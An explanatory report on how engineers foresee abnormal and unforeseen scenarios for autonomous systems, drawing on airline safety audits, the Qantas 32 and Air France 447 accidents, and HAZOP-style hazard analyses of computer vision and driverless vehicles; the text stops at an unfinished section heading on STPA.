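# Foreseeing abnormal scenarios for autonomous systems

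## What an abnormal scenario is, and why a machine needs it foreseen

An autonomous system is a machine or program that pursues its goals without a person directing each step. Examples include driverless cars, some spacecraft and software agents that carry out tasks on a computer. In *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, Sifakis and Harel (2022) distinguish these systems from automated ones, such as thermostats and lifts, which follow a fixed rule towards a very simple goal. An autonomous system must choose among several goals and adapt as its surroundings change.

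Engineers build autonomous systems largely to take over work that people did before, such as piloting, driving and monitoring a plant. People in those jobs also dealt with situations that nobody had planned for. A machine that replaces them needs the same ability, and the most obvious way to provide it is for its designers to think of those situations in advance. Engineers have several methods for doing this, and a long record of situations they failed to foresee.

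### A dead traffic light

A driver comes to a junction where the traffic lights have gone dark. She may never have seen this before, but she slows down, watches the other cars, lets one or two go, makes eye contact with someone and crosses.

The dark junction is an *abnormal scenario*, a sequence of events outside the routine conditions that a system's designers mainly built or trained it for. The driver is the *operator*, the person who controls or supervises a system while it runs, as pilots and plant controllers do. A driverless car at the same junction can handle the scenario if its designers specified a workable response to dark signals, though the scenario is still abnormal. If they specified none, it is an *unforeseen scenario*, even if an engineer once raised the problem in a meeting, because raising it did not give the car a response.

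Suppose a self-driving car's software recognises a traffic light by its lit lamp. This limitation is harmless until a power cut, when the car may treat the junction as one without signals and drive straight through. The unlit signal is a *triggering condition*, a feature of a scenario that turns a limitation of the system into hazardous behaviour. Manufacturers state an *operational design domain*, the conditions (places, speeds, weather, times) in which an automated system should work. The domain gives no protection here unless it excludes power cuts, because the car is on a permitted street, at a permitted speed, in fine weather.

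Engineers look for such things through *hazard analysis*, a structured search for ways a system could cause harm, done before the system is used. One technique relies on *guide words*, prompts such as "no", "more" or "reverse" that analysts apply to each part of a design to suggest deviations. For a signal that shows a light, "no" suggests the dark junction, "more" suggests two lamps lit together, and "reverse" suggests a green light for the wrong road. The *coverage* of the resulting list is the share of relevant scenarios that it includes. Nobody can calculate this share exactly, because nobody knows the full set of relevant scenarios. It is also hard to raise because of the *long tail*, the many kinds of event that are each rare but together common enough to matter. Designers can add a *fallback*, a general response such as stopping, for the system to use when a scenario is missing from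 the list and no specific response applies.

### The argument in steps

The case for more foresight when a system has no operator runs as follows:

1. Designers cannot list every condition that a system will meet.
2. Where a system has an operator, the operator handles some of the conditions that the designers left out.
3. Taking the operator away takes that help away.
4. So, if the system is to be as safe as before, its designers must find more of those conditions before release, or give it a fallback that covers them.

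The opening premise is the least controversial. Marron, Limonad and colleagues (2020), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, give five reasons for it. Inventors will bring out new objects after the system has shipped. Developers skip less likely events to save time and money, and sometimes count on people nearby to deal with them. A successful product ends up in places that its makers do not know. Attackers look on purpose for whatever the makers did not prepare for. And conditions combine in exponentially many ways, more than any testing tool can work through. (Twenty features of a street scene, each of which can be present or absent, already make 1,048,576 combinations.)

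Conventional safety engineering gives each listed hazard one mechanism to detect it, another to contain its effects and a third to restore normal operation. This suits aircraft and factories, but Sifakis and Harel judge it generally prohibitive for autonomous vehicles, for which they cite a catalogue of 176 types of hazard in nine categories. They would keep it for risks that are easy to describe, such as failures of electromechanical parts, but they consider such risks a small fraction of the total.

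Operators fill the gaps partly because designers plan it that way. According to *System Design in the Era of IoT* (2018), designers of critical systems analyse the dangerous situations in detail, identify those the system can handle, and leave the rest to human operators. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, think the dependence goes much deeper, and that most systems work because people adjust what they do to make up for design faults and the limits of the designers' imagination. They cite a study by Cook and Woods, who watched operating theatre staff adapt to new equipment for monitoring patients on heart-lung bypass. Before every operation, technicians had to plug in cables, label channels, zero the sensors and rearrange the display, because otherwise the team could not follow rapid changes in blood pressure. The staff came to call the resulting display the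 "normal" screen. One such study does not establish a claim about most systems, but it does show how people can stop noticing a design gap that they work around every day.

### The tasks that automation leaves over

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of the operator's position. It deals mainly with process plants, where normal running might be automatic while operators handled start-up and abnormal conditions manually. Bainbridge observed that designers may regard the operator as unreliable and try to eliminate him, yet leave him every task they cannot think how to automate. He can end up with an arbitrary collection of tasks and little support in doing them.

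Written procedures cannot cover every possibility, so the operator has to fill in what is missing. Bainbridge found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then count on them for intelligence. Simulator training has a similar limit, because nobody can simulate an unknown fault. Even when engineers can predict a fault, they may not know how the plant will behave if that fault has never happened. She concluded that training should teach general problem-solving strategies rather than specific responses.

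These problems arise even with a person in the control room, and removing that person makes each of them worse. Nobody is left to do the leftover tasks. The procedure is now software, so there is no reader who might notice that it does not fit the case. Engineers cannot test for an unknown fault any more than trainers could simulate it, and there is no longer an operator who could use a good knowledge of the process to reason about the fault when it occurs.

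Some operators of autonomous systems keep a remote person on call, for instance to help a car in trouble. Bainbridge's remarks on taking over from automatic control suggest that this person will have very little information if they must act at once. Plant operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over the controls so that they could get a feel for what the process was doing.

She also considered when a general response will do. If shutting down is simple and inexpensive, the system should shut itself down. An aircraft in the air cannot shut down, so a person or an automatic system has to stabilise it. For failures that develop within a few seconds, she asked for a reliable automatic response, however much it costs. If engineers cannot supply one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued, they should not build the plant.

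Marron and colleagues propose wider fallback rules, such as "when you cannot understand what is happening, slow down". Somebody still has to define what counts as not understanding and what slowing down means. A car on a highway would reduce its speed, while a delivery robot on a factory floor might stop immediately. Sifakis and Harel describe a trusted monitor that checks the output of a complicated controller and switches to a simpler, trusted one when the output violates an essential property. The monitor can catch only violations of properties that someone wrote down. Fallbacks therefore shorten the list of things to foresee, perhaps by a great deal, but they don't handle every situation safely. Stopping, for example, is safe enough for a car at the line of a dark junction but may not be for one already in the middle of it.

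### Four kinds of omission

A machine can lack an adequate response to a scenario for different reasons. The classification below is this report's own and uses the dead traffic light as its example throughout.

- Never thought of: nobody on the design team imagined a power cut at a junction.
- Thought of and ruled out: somebody listed the power cut, and the team dropped it as too rare or too expensive to handle.
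- Covered, but not in the variant that occurred: the car can deal with a dark signal, but this signal has power and flashes red on every side.
- Covered singly, but not in combination: the car can deal with a dark signal and with an ambulance, and nobody checked what it does when an ambulance arrives at a dark signal.

Sifakis and Harel give an example of failure by combination. Four cars, each safe by itself, reach a four-way stop at the same time. Each strictly obeys the right-of-way rule, so they all wait for one another forever. Human drivers resolve this with a wave of the hand, which is not part of any right-of-way rule.

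Marron and colleagues draw a related distinction when they define the unexpected. A system may have no representation of a concept, or it may have one but fail at run time to connect it with the object in front of it. For example, a car may have no notion of a dark signal, or it may have the notion but not recognise a dark signal with a plastic bag over it, in which case its designers have missed a variant.

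The sorting matters because each kind of scenario needs a different remedy. A wider search helps with events that nobody imagined, but it doesn't help with events that the team listed and then struck off. In those cases, the problem is the estimate of likelihood or the budget behind the decision. Analysts have to look for variants by changing the details of scenarios they already have, and for combinations by putting those scenarios together. The number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable without a rule for choosing among them.

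These distinctions are not sharp. A flashing red signal can count as a variant of signal failure or as a separate event, depending on how finely the list divides events. A company may record its decision to rule out a scenario only in its own files, so an outsider can easily mistake the decision for an oversight.

### What people and machines each do better

The belief that people are the ones to improvise has an older source. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts (1951) and nine other psychologists advised American planners on which air-traffic control jobs to give to people and which to machines. Their eleven statements comparing the two became known as the Fitts list.

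| People surpass present-day machines in | Present-day machines surpass people in |
|---|---|
| detecting very small amounts of light or sound | responding quickly and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| perceiving patterns of light or sound | repetitive, routine tasks |
| improvising and using flexible procedures | storing information briefly and then erasing it completely |
| storing a great deal for long periods and recalling what is relevant | deductive reasoning, including computation |
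| inductive reasoning | doing many different things at once |
| exercising judgement | |

The argument about unforeseen scenarios rests on people's ability to improvise and use judgement. Fitts and his colleagues wrote that a machine will try only as many kinds of solution as its designer planned for, whereas people in problem-solving experiments may try many different solutions to the same problem. An experienced controller facing a new kind of emergency may still draw on similar ones he has seen. The researchers considered this flexibility a form of insurance against complete breakdown.

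de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, review sixty years of criticism of the list. Opponents call it static and outdated, and say that people and machines work together and change each other's tasks, so that a comparison of separate strengths misleads. De Winter and Dodou defend it as a rough theory that captures the main regularity, namely that a function is worth automating when the machine does it better.

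Hollnagel and Dekker are harsher and place Fitts at the head of a tradition that treats human variability as a defect. Their case is weaker than it looks, because a sentence about improving the worker that they attribute to Fitts comes from the report's foreword, which Morris Viteles wrote. Viteles was quoting an early nineteenth-century textbook, and he went on to favour the principle that machines should suit people.

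De Winter and Dodou also record a more damaging criticism, that the list omits tasks that neither people nor machines do well. Handling a sudden emergency of an unknown kind could be one of them.

### Two objections

People fail in emergencies too. Fitts and his colleagues noted that under extreme stress some people break down completely while others perform creditably. They also thought people were such poor monitors that, as a rule, machines should monitor people. Bainbridge called people impressive problem-solvers when they have time, but less effective when they don't. She added that even a highly motivated person can watch a display for only about half an hour if little happens on it, and that manual skills decay without use, so automation itself causes some of the failures. If operators rescue few situations, or cause about as many accidents as they prevent, removing them does little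 harm and the argument is much weaker. Only counts of what operators actually do can settle this, and some of that evidence comes from ordinary airline flights.

A more general machine might also be able to improvise. The 1951 report qualified its own list by saying that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do". Machines already do some of what the list assigned to humans, such as perception, for which Sifakis and Harel name neural networks as the best current technology in vehicles. Marron and colleagues argue that machines can handle unexpected events at the first encounter, because people do. They point to motorists in Japan in 2011 who met a tsunami wave and turned round, some of them probably because they saw the cars ahead turning. A vehicle could also copy other drivers, call for help, or prod an unknown object in its path to find out whether it is an empty box.

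These proposals come without test results, and several depend on sensors, robotic arms or general knowledge that designers must provide beforehand. Software agents built on language models have since strengthened the objection, because they work out steps that nobody wrote down for them. But a response that nobody specified can also be harmful, so the designers of these agents have to foresee what the agents might devise as well as what might happen to them.

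## Airline pilots: what people correct on ordinary flights

Airlines know more than most industries about what operators do on an ordinary day, because many of them send trained observers to sit in the cockpit. In a Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA), an observer watches one crew through one flight and records every *threat*, such as a storm or a failed instrument, and what the crew did about it. Klinect, Murray and colleagues (2003), in *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA)*, started from the premise that crews make errors and meet threats every day, and that what matters is how they manage them. These audits can test the claim that operators handle some of the conditions that designers left out.

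### One flight in five

The *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) draws on audits of 9,155 flights worldwide. Two American aviation committees set up the working group, with members from regulators, manufacturers, airlines, pilots' organisations and universities, to study how crews use systems such as the autopilot. Observers noted an aircraft malfunction as a threat on 20% of the flights and bad weather on almost 60%. Only one flight in ten went as the crew had first entered it into the flight computer.

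The malfunction category is broad. It includes faults that the crew detected in engines, flight controls, automation and other systems, as well as items on the minimum equipment list, which specifies what may be out of order when an aircraft departs. These items counted only if they affected the operation of the flight, but the crew could have known about them before the doors closed. The audit guidance of the FAA, the American aviation regulator, groups faults and minimum-equipment items in the same way. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the two were the most common threats from within the airline in IranAir's first audit, and half of all threats arose during preflight and taxi. The 20% figure therefore does not mean that something breaks in the air on one flight in five. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019)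 describes the figure as malfunctions "requiring flight crew intervention", which is somewhat stronger than what the observers recorded.

Crews handle most malfunctions by following written procedures. According to the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group, engineers understand most failure modes well and cover them with a redundant part or a written procedure. A malfunction with an adequate checklist is therefore abnormal but foreseen. In rare cases, the crew has to rely on knowledge and experience because no checklist exists or several failures call for several checklists at once. One of the group's examples is a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 in 2005 whose software accepted data from an accelerometer already known to be faulty. The aircraft's documents gave the crew no specific instructions for the upset that followed. In another example, both engines of a British Airways 777 lost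 thrust at low height on the approach to Heathrow in 2008. This had never happened before, and the pilots kept the wings level until the aircraft hit the ground.

The group classed a failure as unanticipated by designers if it had no checklist or procedure. Such failures were much more common among the 20 major incidents it reviewed (formally investigated events that stopped short of an accident) than among the 26 accidents. Pilots kept some of these incidents from becoming accidents, but investigators often chose to look into them because the failure was unexpected, so the proportions are weak evidence of how often pilots prevent accidents this way.

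There is better evidence that the industry leaves gaps for pilots on purpose. The group found that pilots frequently reduce risk and that "the aviation system is designed to rely on that mitigation". For example, the navigation database has errors in some holding patterns (the loops that aircraft fly while they wait), and pilots have to check them against other information. Regulators may also accept an aircraft that doesn't automatically update its position at the runway if its pilots confirm on a map that the position is right to within 1,000 feet. A pilotless aircraft would need a correct database or another way to check.

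### Holbrook's calculation

Accident statistics give a much less flattering picture of pilots. By the estimates that Holbrook and Null (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Focusing on Human Error*, cite, human error plays a part in up to 80% of aviation accidents. Jon Holbrook, a NASA researcher, set this beside the 20% from the audits and applied both percentages to ten years of jet traffic. Boeing's statistics for 2007–2016 give about 244 million departures and 388 accidents worldwide, or one accident in roughly 629,000 flights. The rest is arithmetic:

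- Pilots managed a malfunction on 20% of 244 million flights, or 48.8 million.
- Human error contributed to 80% of 388 accidents, or about 310.
- Dividing 48.8 million by 310 gives about 157,000 managed malfunctions for each accident involving human error.

A NASA team presented the result as a "thought exercise" in *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article from the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a union that campaigns against smaller cockpit crews. The union's position doesn't affect the arithmetic, but it is a reason to read the wording carefully, because the article counts each of these malfunctions as an intervention that kept a flight safe.

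The calculation compares a task, handling a malfunction, with an outcome, an accident. Nobody knows how many of the 48.8 million flights would have ended in an accident if the crew had done nothing about the malfunction. The chance may be close to zero for a broken item that mechanics had already noted on the ground, but it is considerable for an engine that fails just after take-off.

The ratio is still useful as a threshold. If more than one in 157,000 of those flights would have had an accident without the crew's action, then pilots prevented more accidents by managing malfunctions than human error helped to cause. That threshold is low, and it would be surprising if crews did not exceed it. The 80% share for human error is also an upper estimate, and a smaller share would lower the threshold further (at 60%, to about one in 210,000).

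But the threshold applies only if nobody and nothing would respond to a malfunction without pilots, and no one proposes to build such an airliner. A pilotless aircraft would run the checklists itself, and might do so faster than a crew when the checklist is good. Testing the premise would require a count of the malfunctions that no checklist covers adequately, which neither the audits nor Boeing's accident figures provide.

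Pilots also cause some of the problems they correct. In the audits, crews caught 52% of their errors in using the automation before another error or an unsafe aircraft state followed. These errors would not occur on an aircraft without a crew, though its programmers could well introduce others.

### What accident records leave out

Holbrook and colleagues explain why the count is missing with a story from the Second World War. Analysts plotted the bullet holes on returning Allied bombers to decide where to add armour. The first idea was to protect the places with the most holes. The statistician Abraham Wald pointed out that these aircraft had survived their hits, so the armour belonged where they had no holes, because bombers hit there had not come back.

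Aviation safety investigators study accidents closely but hardly look at flights that land safely. If a pilot notices early that an approach is getting too fast and slows down, there is no event to report. Reporting forms also have more categories for what went wrong than for how people responded. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which receives almost 2,000 reports a week, has 14 categories for the kind of anomaly, 17 for the primary problem and 16 for contributing problems, but only four for what an air traffic controller did about it. Controllers told NASA researchers that adapting to disturbances was what they were paid to do, so they saw little reason to report it.

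The safety case for replacing pilots with automation depends on how many accidents pilots prevent as well as how many they cause. In its 2016 plan for air taxis, Uber observed that pilot error was a leading cause of fatalities and concluded that operators should move to full autonomy as quickly as possible. The observation may be right, but it doesn't support the conclusion on its own. Holbrook and Null object that a design meant to protect a system from its error-prone operators can also remove their ability to step in.

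*Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) describes a closely related mistake with driverless cars, which it calls the "human filter pitfall". Crash data from human drivers include the situations that people find hard, but omit those they handle easily and many dangerous ones they avoid before they develop. A developer who tests a car only against the common types of human crash may produce a car that handles all of them but fails at something no human driver would think to mention. The dead traffic light could be such a case, since drivers who cross safely don't generate crash reports.

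The pitfall also affects parts with a good record. Koopman and his co-authors imagine an automatic emergency brake that works badly when an obstacle lies in a tight curve. Human drivers habitually slow down for such curves, so the weakness never appears in the brake's service history. A driverless car that takes the curve as fast as its tyres allow would expose it. We can count crashes to learn whether robotaxis crash more or less often than people, but the crash record is a poor guide to what designers need to test in advance.

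### NASA's search for successes

For the 2019 NASA study, Holbrook and colleagues looked for the missing evidence by interviewing 21 airline pilots during breaks at an American airport, asking each for a specific unplanned or unexpected event from routine flying. They also interviewed 12 control-tower controllers with an average of 33 years' experience. They sorted the accounts into four abilities: anticipating, monitoring, responding and learning. Pilots described working out early that a published arrival route would not be usable, listening to other crews on the radio, watching for signs that a colleague had too much to do, and putting off a decision until they knew more. One crew reported a bird strike over a shared frequency to warn the aircraft behind, although doing so took up their time and did not help their own flight.

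Nine of the 12 controllers said that at least once a week they made traffic decisions that no policy or procedure explicitly specified, and seven said they did so daily. This directly supports the idea that people fill gaps in procedures. But the sample is tiny, and the researchers gave the controllers a presentation on the principles of resilience before asking how often they showed it, which may well have raised the estimates. The pilots did not have to estimate how often their events occurred, so their interviews show what kinds of behaviour occurred but not how often.

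The researchers then looked for traces of the same behaviour in flight recorder data. They trained a neural network on 500 flights that were too fast at 1,000 feet on the approach and 500 that were not, so that it could recognise the patterns that come before excessive speed. They then searched the normal flights for moments when the predicted risk rose and fell. In one of their two published examples, the selected speed was higher than usual until somebody reset it. In the other, the aircraft was descending unusually fast and gaining speed until the pilot slowed the descent. Both flights were within limits at 1,000 feet, so an ordinary monitoring programme, which only flags flights that exceed a limit, would not have flagged either one.

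They also examined 980 departures from Barcelona. Before take-off, pilots must move the rudder, ailerons and elevators through their full range, but they can choose when and where. Almost half did it at the same right-angled turn onto the taxiway beside the runway, and about two-thirds did it at one of five such turns. The researchers suggest this is because pilots wait for a moment when they have little else to do and can see that take-off is near.

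These are examples of skilled routine work, which limits what they prove. A well-designed autopilot could control its speed on approach, and a machine could check its control surfaces anywhere. The recorder data also don't show the pilots' motives, as the researchers acknowledge. The study's strongest evidence that written procedures don't fully describe the work is an earlier analysis it cites, in which Stewart and others examined more than 10 million flights into 32 American airports. Only 12.4% kept fully to the height and track of the published arrival routes. It is unknown whether the rest deviated because of storms, traffic or convenience, but anyone who programmed an aircraft from the published routes alone would have a poor description of how airliners arrive.

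### Two emergencies

Two well-documented flights show how much a crew's value depends on the situation. On 4 November 2010, an engine burst on Qantas flight 32, an Airbus A380, a few minutes after the plane left Singapore for Sydney. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA* (2013), traces the failure to a fatigue crack in an oil pipe. Leaking oil caught fire, a turbine disc broke loose and burst, and its pieces cut through wiring and damaged several of the aircraft's systems.

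The aircraft's monitoring computer displayed a long series of faults, each with its own procedure, and the pilots spent about 50 minutes working through them. They did not move fuel between tanks, as some procedures required, because they were unsure whether the fuel system was still intact. When they entered the faults into the program that calculates landing distance, it returned no result. They removed the settings for a wet runway, since the runway was dry, and the program then calculated that they would stop with 100 metres to spare. They also tested how the aircraft handled before committing to the approach. After landing, fuel was leaking near hot brakes and one engine would not shut down, and the crew judged it safer to bring passengers off by stairs than to evacuate them by slide. None of the 469 people aboard was hurt.

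The designers had considered engine bursts, since certification rules require them to assume that a disc can burst and to limit the damage. But they lacked an adequate response to this combination of damage, in which the right procedure for one fault could be wrong because of another. A search that followed fragments along many possible paths and recorded everything they would disable together might have found similar combinations. The Bureau recommended that regulators use the damage from this flight to improve their guidance. The crew's success may not be typical, because five pilots were in the cockpit, two of them for a check flight. The aircraft's remaining flight-control computers also helped by keeping it controllable.

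On 1 June 2009, the crew of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, faced a much simpler fault. The French investigators, the Bureau d'Enquêtes et d'Analyses (BEA, 2012), concluded in their final report that ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected because the speed readings were inconsistent, and two co-pilots had to fly the aircraft while the captain was resting. The bad readings lasted about a minute at most. The written procedure was essentially to hold a suitable nose angle and engine thrust until the correct readings returned.

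The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up instead. The aircraft climbed to almost 38,000 feet and stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The warning then stopped although the aircraft was still stalled, because the system was designed to reject angle readings when the measured speed was extremely low. When the pilot lowered the nose, the speed rose enough for the warning to start again, as if he had done the wrong thing. The aircraft hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people aboard died.

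The industry had foreseen blocked probes. Crews on other Airbus flights had lost their airspeed in the same way and kept control, and according to the BEA, the safety case relied on pilots to recognise the problem quickly and apply the procedure. The designers had specified a response, but it depended on a startled crew who had no training in flying by hand at high altitude. They missed the combination of that surprise with a warning that stopped sounding in a deep stall. An analyst who asked what the warning does when it has no valid speed could have found the problem with the warning at a desk. A machine might have done better than the crew here, because a rule to hold the nose angle and thrust for a minute is easy to program. An aircraft without a crew would have needed such a rule, because it could not hand over control.

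Errors like those on Air France 447 also occurred in other accidents. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group classified 26 accidents, all with final reports available by July 2009, so Air France 447 was not among them. More than 60% involved errors in flying by hand, and the errors listed include wrong recovery from a stall and failure to take control properly after the autopilot disconnected. The group had selected accidents that involved flight-path systems, so the percentage does not apply to accidents in general. The finding is consistent with Bainbridge's warning that automation erodes the skills people need when it stops.

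Crews can have trouble with a standard fallback if they seldom use it. When an approach is unstable, for example too fast or too high, a crew can break it off and climb away. In the audits, crews did this on only 3% of unstable approaches, and 98% of those manoeuvres went outside some limit, such as the maximum speed for the flaps. Continuing the approach usually worked, since 87% of unstable approaches ended in a landing within all limits, but crews got little practice at climbing away.

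### How far the premise holds

Pilots handle conditions that designers left out. Qantas 32 is a clear case, and the industry's rules rely on pilots to make up for known weaknesses in equipment. The claim that pilots do this often is much weaker. Most of the malfunctions behind the 20% already have a written procedure, and nobody has measured how many accidents would follow if a machine carried out those procedures as well as flying the plane.

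A company that wanted to remove the pilots would therefore face two jobs. The easier one is to turn the existing checklists into software, including the judgement about when a checklist doesn't fit. This is laborious, but the list of conditions mostly exists, and audit observers' narratives could add many of the small corrections that accident reports omit. The much harder job is to find combinations like the one on Qantas 32 before they happen. The checklists and audits aren't enough for this, because a sample of 9,155 flights will contain few such events or none.

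## Hazard lists made by experts and by language models: HAZOP, CV-HAZOP and STPA

Flight audits and accident reports contain only what has already happened. Hazard analysis starts from the design instead, so analysts can in principle find a dangerous event before it has ever happened. In a *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP), a well-established method that comes from chemical plants, a team of experts goes through the design part by part and asks how each part could depart from what its designers intended. Liang and Sin (2026) note in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* that the process industries use HAZOP widely, although it requires long discussions among experts and a lot of manual documentation.

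### A pipe and a camera

The team first divides the plant into parts small enough to discuss, such as a single pipe. They list each part's parameters, such as flow, temperature and pressure. Then they apply every guide word to every parameter and decide what each combination could mean. For each combination that makes sense, they record the possible causes, the consequences and the safeguards.

Suppose a pipe carries cooling water to a reactor that produces heat. The team combines "no" with "flow" and considers what could stop the water, such as a failed pump, a closed valve or a blockage. Without the water, the reactor would overheat. The team notes that the plant has a temperature alarm and a spare pump, and somebody may point out that one power cut would stop both pumps because they share a power supply. The team then considers "more", "less" and "reverse" flow. It skips "reverse" for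 temperature because the combination has no meaning. Applying "no" to an aircraft's airspeed reading leads to the question about the stall warning on Air France 447.

In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues (2015) applied HAZOP to computer vision, the software that extracts information from images. They also considered two alternatives. In failure modes and effects analysis, engineers list the ways each component can fail and trace the effects. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident, such as a car hitting the one in front, and work back to the events that could cause it, such as too much speed combined with too little braking. Zendel and colleagues preferred HAZOP because a team can start it with little knowledge of the system and because the guide words give people ideas.

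Here is one row for the pipe and one for a camera:

| | Pipe | Camera |
|---|---|---|
| Part | Cooling-water pipe | Camera electronics |
| Parameter | Flow | Exposure |
| Guide word | No | Less |
| Meaning | No water reaches the reactor | The exposure time is shorter than expected |
| Possible cause | Stopped pump, closed valve, blockage | A bright sky misleads the automatic exposure |
| Consequence | The reactor overheats | The sensor captures less light, and the software cannot match details in dark areas |
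| Safeguard | Temperature alarm, spare pump | Underexposed images in the test set |

The meaning and consequence in the camera row follow an entry in the published list. The cause and safeguard were added for illustration, because Zendel and colleagues record a meaning, its consequences and a hazard for each combination. But the safeguard reflects how they use the list, since each entry also serves as a rough specification for a test image.

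### How CV-HAZOP models vision

A HAZOP divides a model of the system into parts. A chemical plant comes with drawings, but computer vision in general had no equivalent, so Zendel and colleagues built a model around the flow of information. In their model, a scene contains all the information the software needs. Light carries some of it to the camera, the camera turns it into data, and the algorithm interprets the data. Information can disappear or become distorted at every step. They define a hazard as anything that causes such a loss and assign it to the place where the loss first occurs.

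The model has seven locations: the light sources, the medium that the light passes through (such as air or fog), individual objects, the relations between several objects, the camera's optics and mechanics, its electronics, and the algorithm. Light can bounce between many objects before it reaches the camera, so this part of the model forms a loop. Each location has its own parameters. For the medium, these are transparency, colour, texture, wave properties such as polarisation, and particles.

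The team used the seven standard guide words ("no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than") and added ten for space and time, such as "close or remote" and "faster or slower". Fifty-two parameters and 17 guide words give 884 combinations. Some had no meaning and others had several, and the final list has 947 entries. At least three authors worked on each location and compared their results. In an article about the project, Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger report that nine computer vision experts spent a year on the analysis.

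Many of the entries describe things that people seldom notice. "No" applied to texture gives a blank surface, where software that compares two images can find nothing to match. "Close" applied to reflections gives a large mirror image that the software may take for a real scene. Regularly spaced objects, such as a row of identical posts, can make the software confuse one object with another. Drivers cope with blank walls and rows of posts all the time, so these entries could help a developer avoid the "human filter pitfall" of relying on crash records.

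### What the test sets lacked

Zendel and colleagues tried out the list on stereo vision, in which software compares images from two side-by-side cameras and calculates distances from how far each point shifts between them. Six experts reviewed the 947 entries. They judged 552 not applicable, could not decide on 106 from the images alone, and kept 289 as relevant. Then they looked for at least one example of each relevant hazard in three widely used test sets.

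| Test set | Content | Image pairs | Hazards found | Share of the 289 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 | Indoor scenes | 26 | 34 | 12% |
| Middlebury 2014 | Indoor scenes | 23 | 57 | 20% |
| KITTI | Road scenes | 194 | 76 | 26% |

The three counts add up to 167, so at least 122 of the 289 hazards were missing from all three sets, and more if any hazard appeared in more than one. Most of the hazards the experts found involved too much or too little light, surfaces without texture, or one object hiding another. Many effects of fog and other media, of several light sources together, and of the sensor itself were absent.

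To test whether the listed hazards cause errors in the software, the experts outlined the hazardous areas in the images and measured how often six stereo algorithms misplaced a pixel by more than two pixels. For every algorithm on every test set, the error rate was 1.05 to 2.23 times as high in the outlined areas as in the whole image. Boxes of the same size at random positions gave about the same error rate as the whole image, so the size of the areas does not explain the difference. This is good evidence that the entries describe real difficulties, but the test cannot reveal hazards that are missing from the list, because nobody outlined those.

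The road scenes also had incomplete reference data. KITTI's true distances came from a laser scanner, which supplied them for only 46% of all pixels and 37% of those in the hazardous areas. Reflective, transparent and very dark surfaces are hard for both the laser and the cameras to measure, so the reference data are sparser where testers most need them.

Two years later, in *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2017) acknowledged that analysts could read the same general entry in very different ways. For each relevant entry, they agreed on one description of what a test image had to show. They also removed duplicates, and about 750 general entries became 117 specific ones. At least two people examined each test set. They found 48 of the 117 hazards somewhere in the Middlebury, KITTI, Sintel, Freiburg and HCI sets, and 50 in none of them. They appear to have set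 aside the other 19 because the affected area was too small, the true distances were missing or the experts disagreed.

Some of the missing hazards are exotic, such as a camera between two parallel mirrors. Others could happen to any car, including dried mud on one lens, a cracked lens, a cloud of pollen or small leaves, and one camera slightly out of focus. More images did not add much coverage. The Middlebury sets covered 14 hazards with a few dozen images, while the Freiburg set covered 16 with over 35,000 computer-generated images, though the analysts left out its most chaotic scenes.

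The two studies also show that a coverage percentage depends on the hazard list used. KITTI covered 26% of the relevant hazards in 2015 but 12% (14 of 117) in 2017, even though the analysts had included a second, newer set of KITTI images. The drop came from the change of list, since the later one had fewer entries and stricter conditions for counting one as found. Such a percentage is useful for comparing two test sets against the same list and for deciding which images to make next, but it does not measure the share of all relevant scenarios that a test set covers.

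### Thousands of scenarios for one slow vehicle

A hazard list for a driverless car has to cover steering, braking and traffic as well as vision, so the number of combinations rises quickly. *Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development* (Graubohm, Stolte and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier analysis of an unmanned vehicle that protects roadworks on a motorway's hard shoulder. The analysts closely followed ISO 26262, the car industry's standard on malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, and paired each possible malfunction with each driving situation. This produced more than 21,000 potentially hazardous scenarios for one limited use.

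Many of these were duplicates in practice. Graubohm and colleagues give the example of a car that drifts into the path of oncoming traffic. They list nine possible causes, including inaccurate lane detection, a wrong position on the map, a bad steering signal and a defective wheel. An analyst who starts from malfunctions has to assess the same near-collision nine times.

They propose to start from what an outside observer would see the car do. For each situation, the analysts describe the desired movement and then consider six departures from it: the car fails to accelerate, brake or turn when it should, or it accelerates, brakes or turns when it should not. The list then needs an entry for each departure in each situation, instead of each malfunction in each situation. With 100 situations and 90 malfunctions, it would shrink from 9,000 entries to 600.

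The shorter list leaves out the reason for each failure. If one of the situations is a junction with working lights, "the car does not brake when it should" already covers a collision with crossing traffic. An engineer could read that entry, improve the detection of red lights and never consider a power cut. A junction with its lights out has to be included from the start, and the six departures don't help the engineer choose the situations.

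Khatun, Wagner and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Conceptual Approaches to Identify the Hazardous Scenarios in Safety Analysis* that a machine-learning model could combine driving events with HAZOP guide words. In their example, a car's camera misses a lane marking during a lane change, and guide words such as "no" and "late" help identify a rear-end collision as a possible result. They did not test the idea. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025) explain in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* that under ISO 21448, another standard for road vehicles, manufacturers should reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. Demand for methods that identify such scenarios will therefore probably continue.

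### STPA at a dark junction

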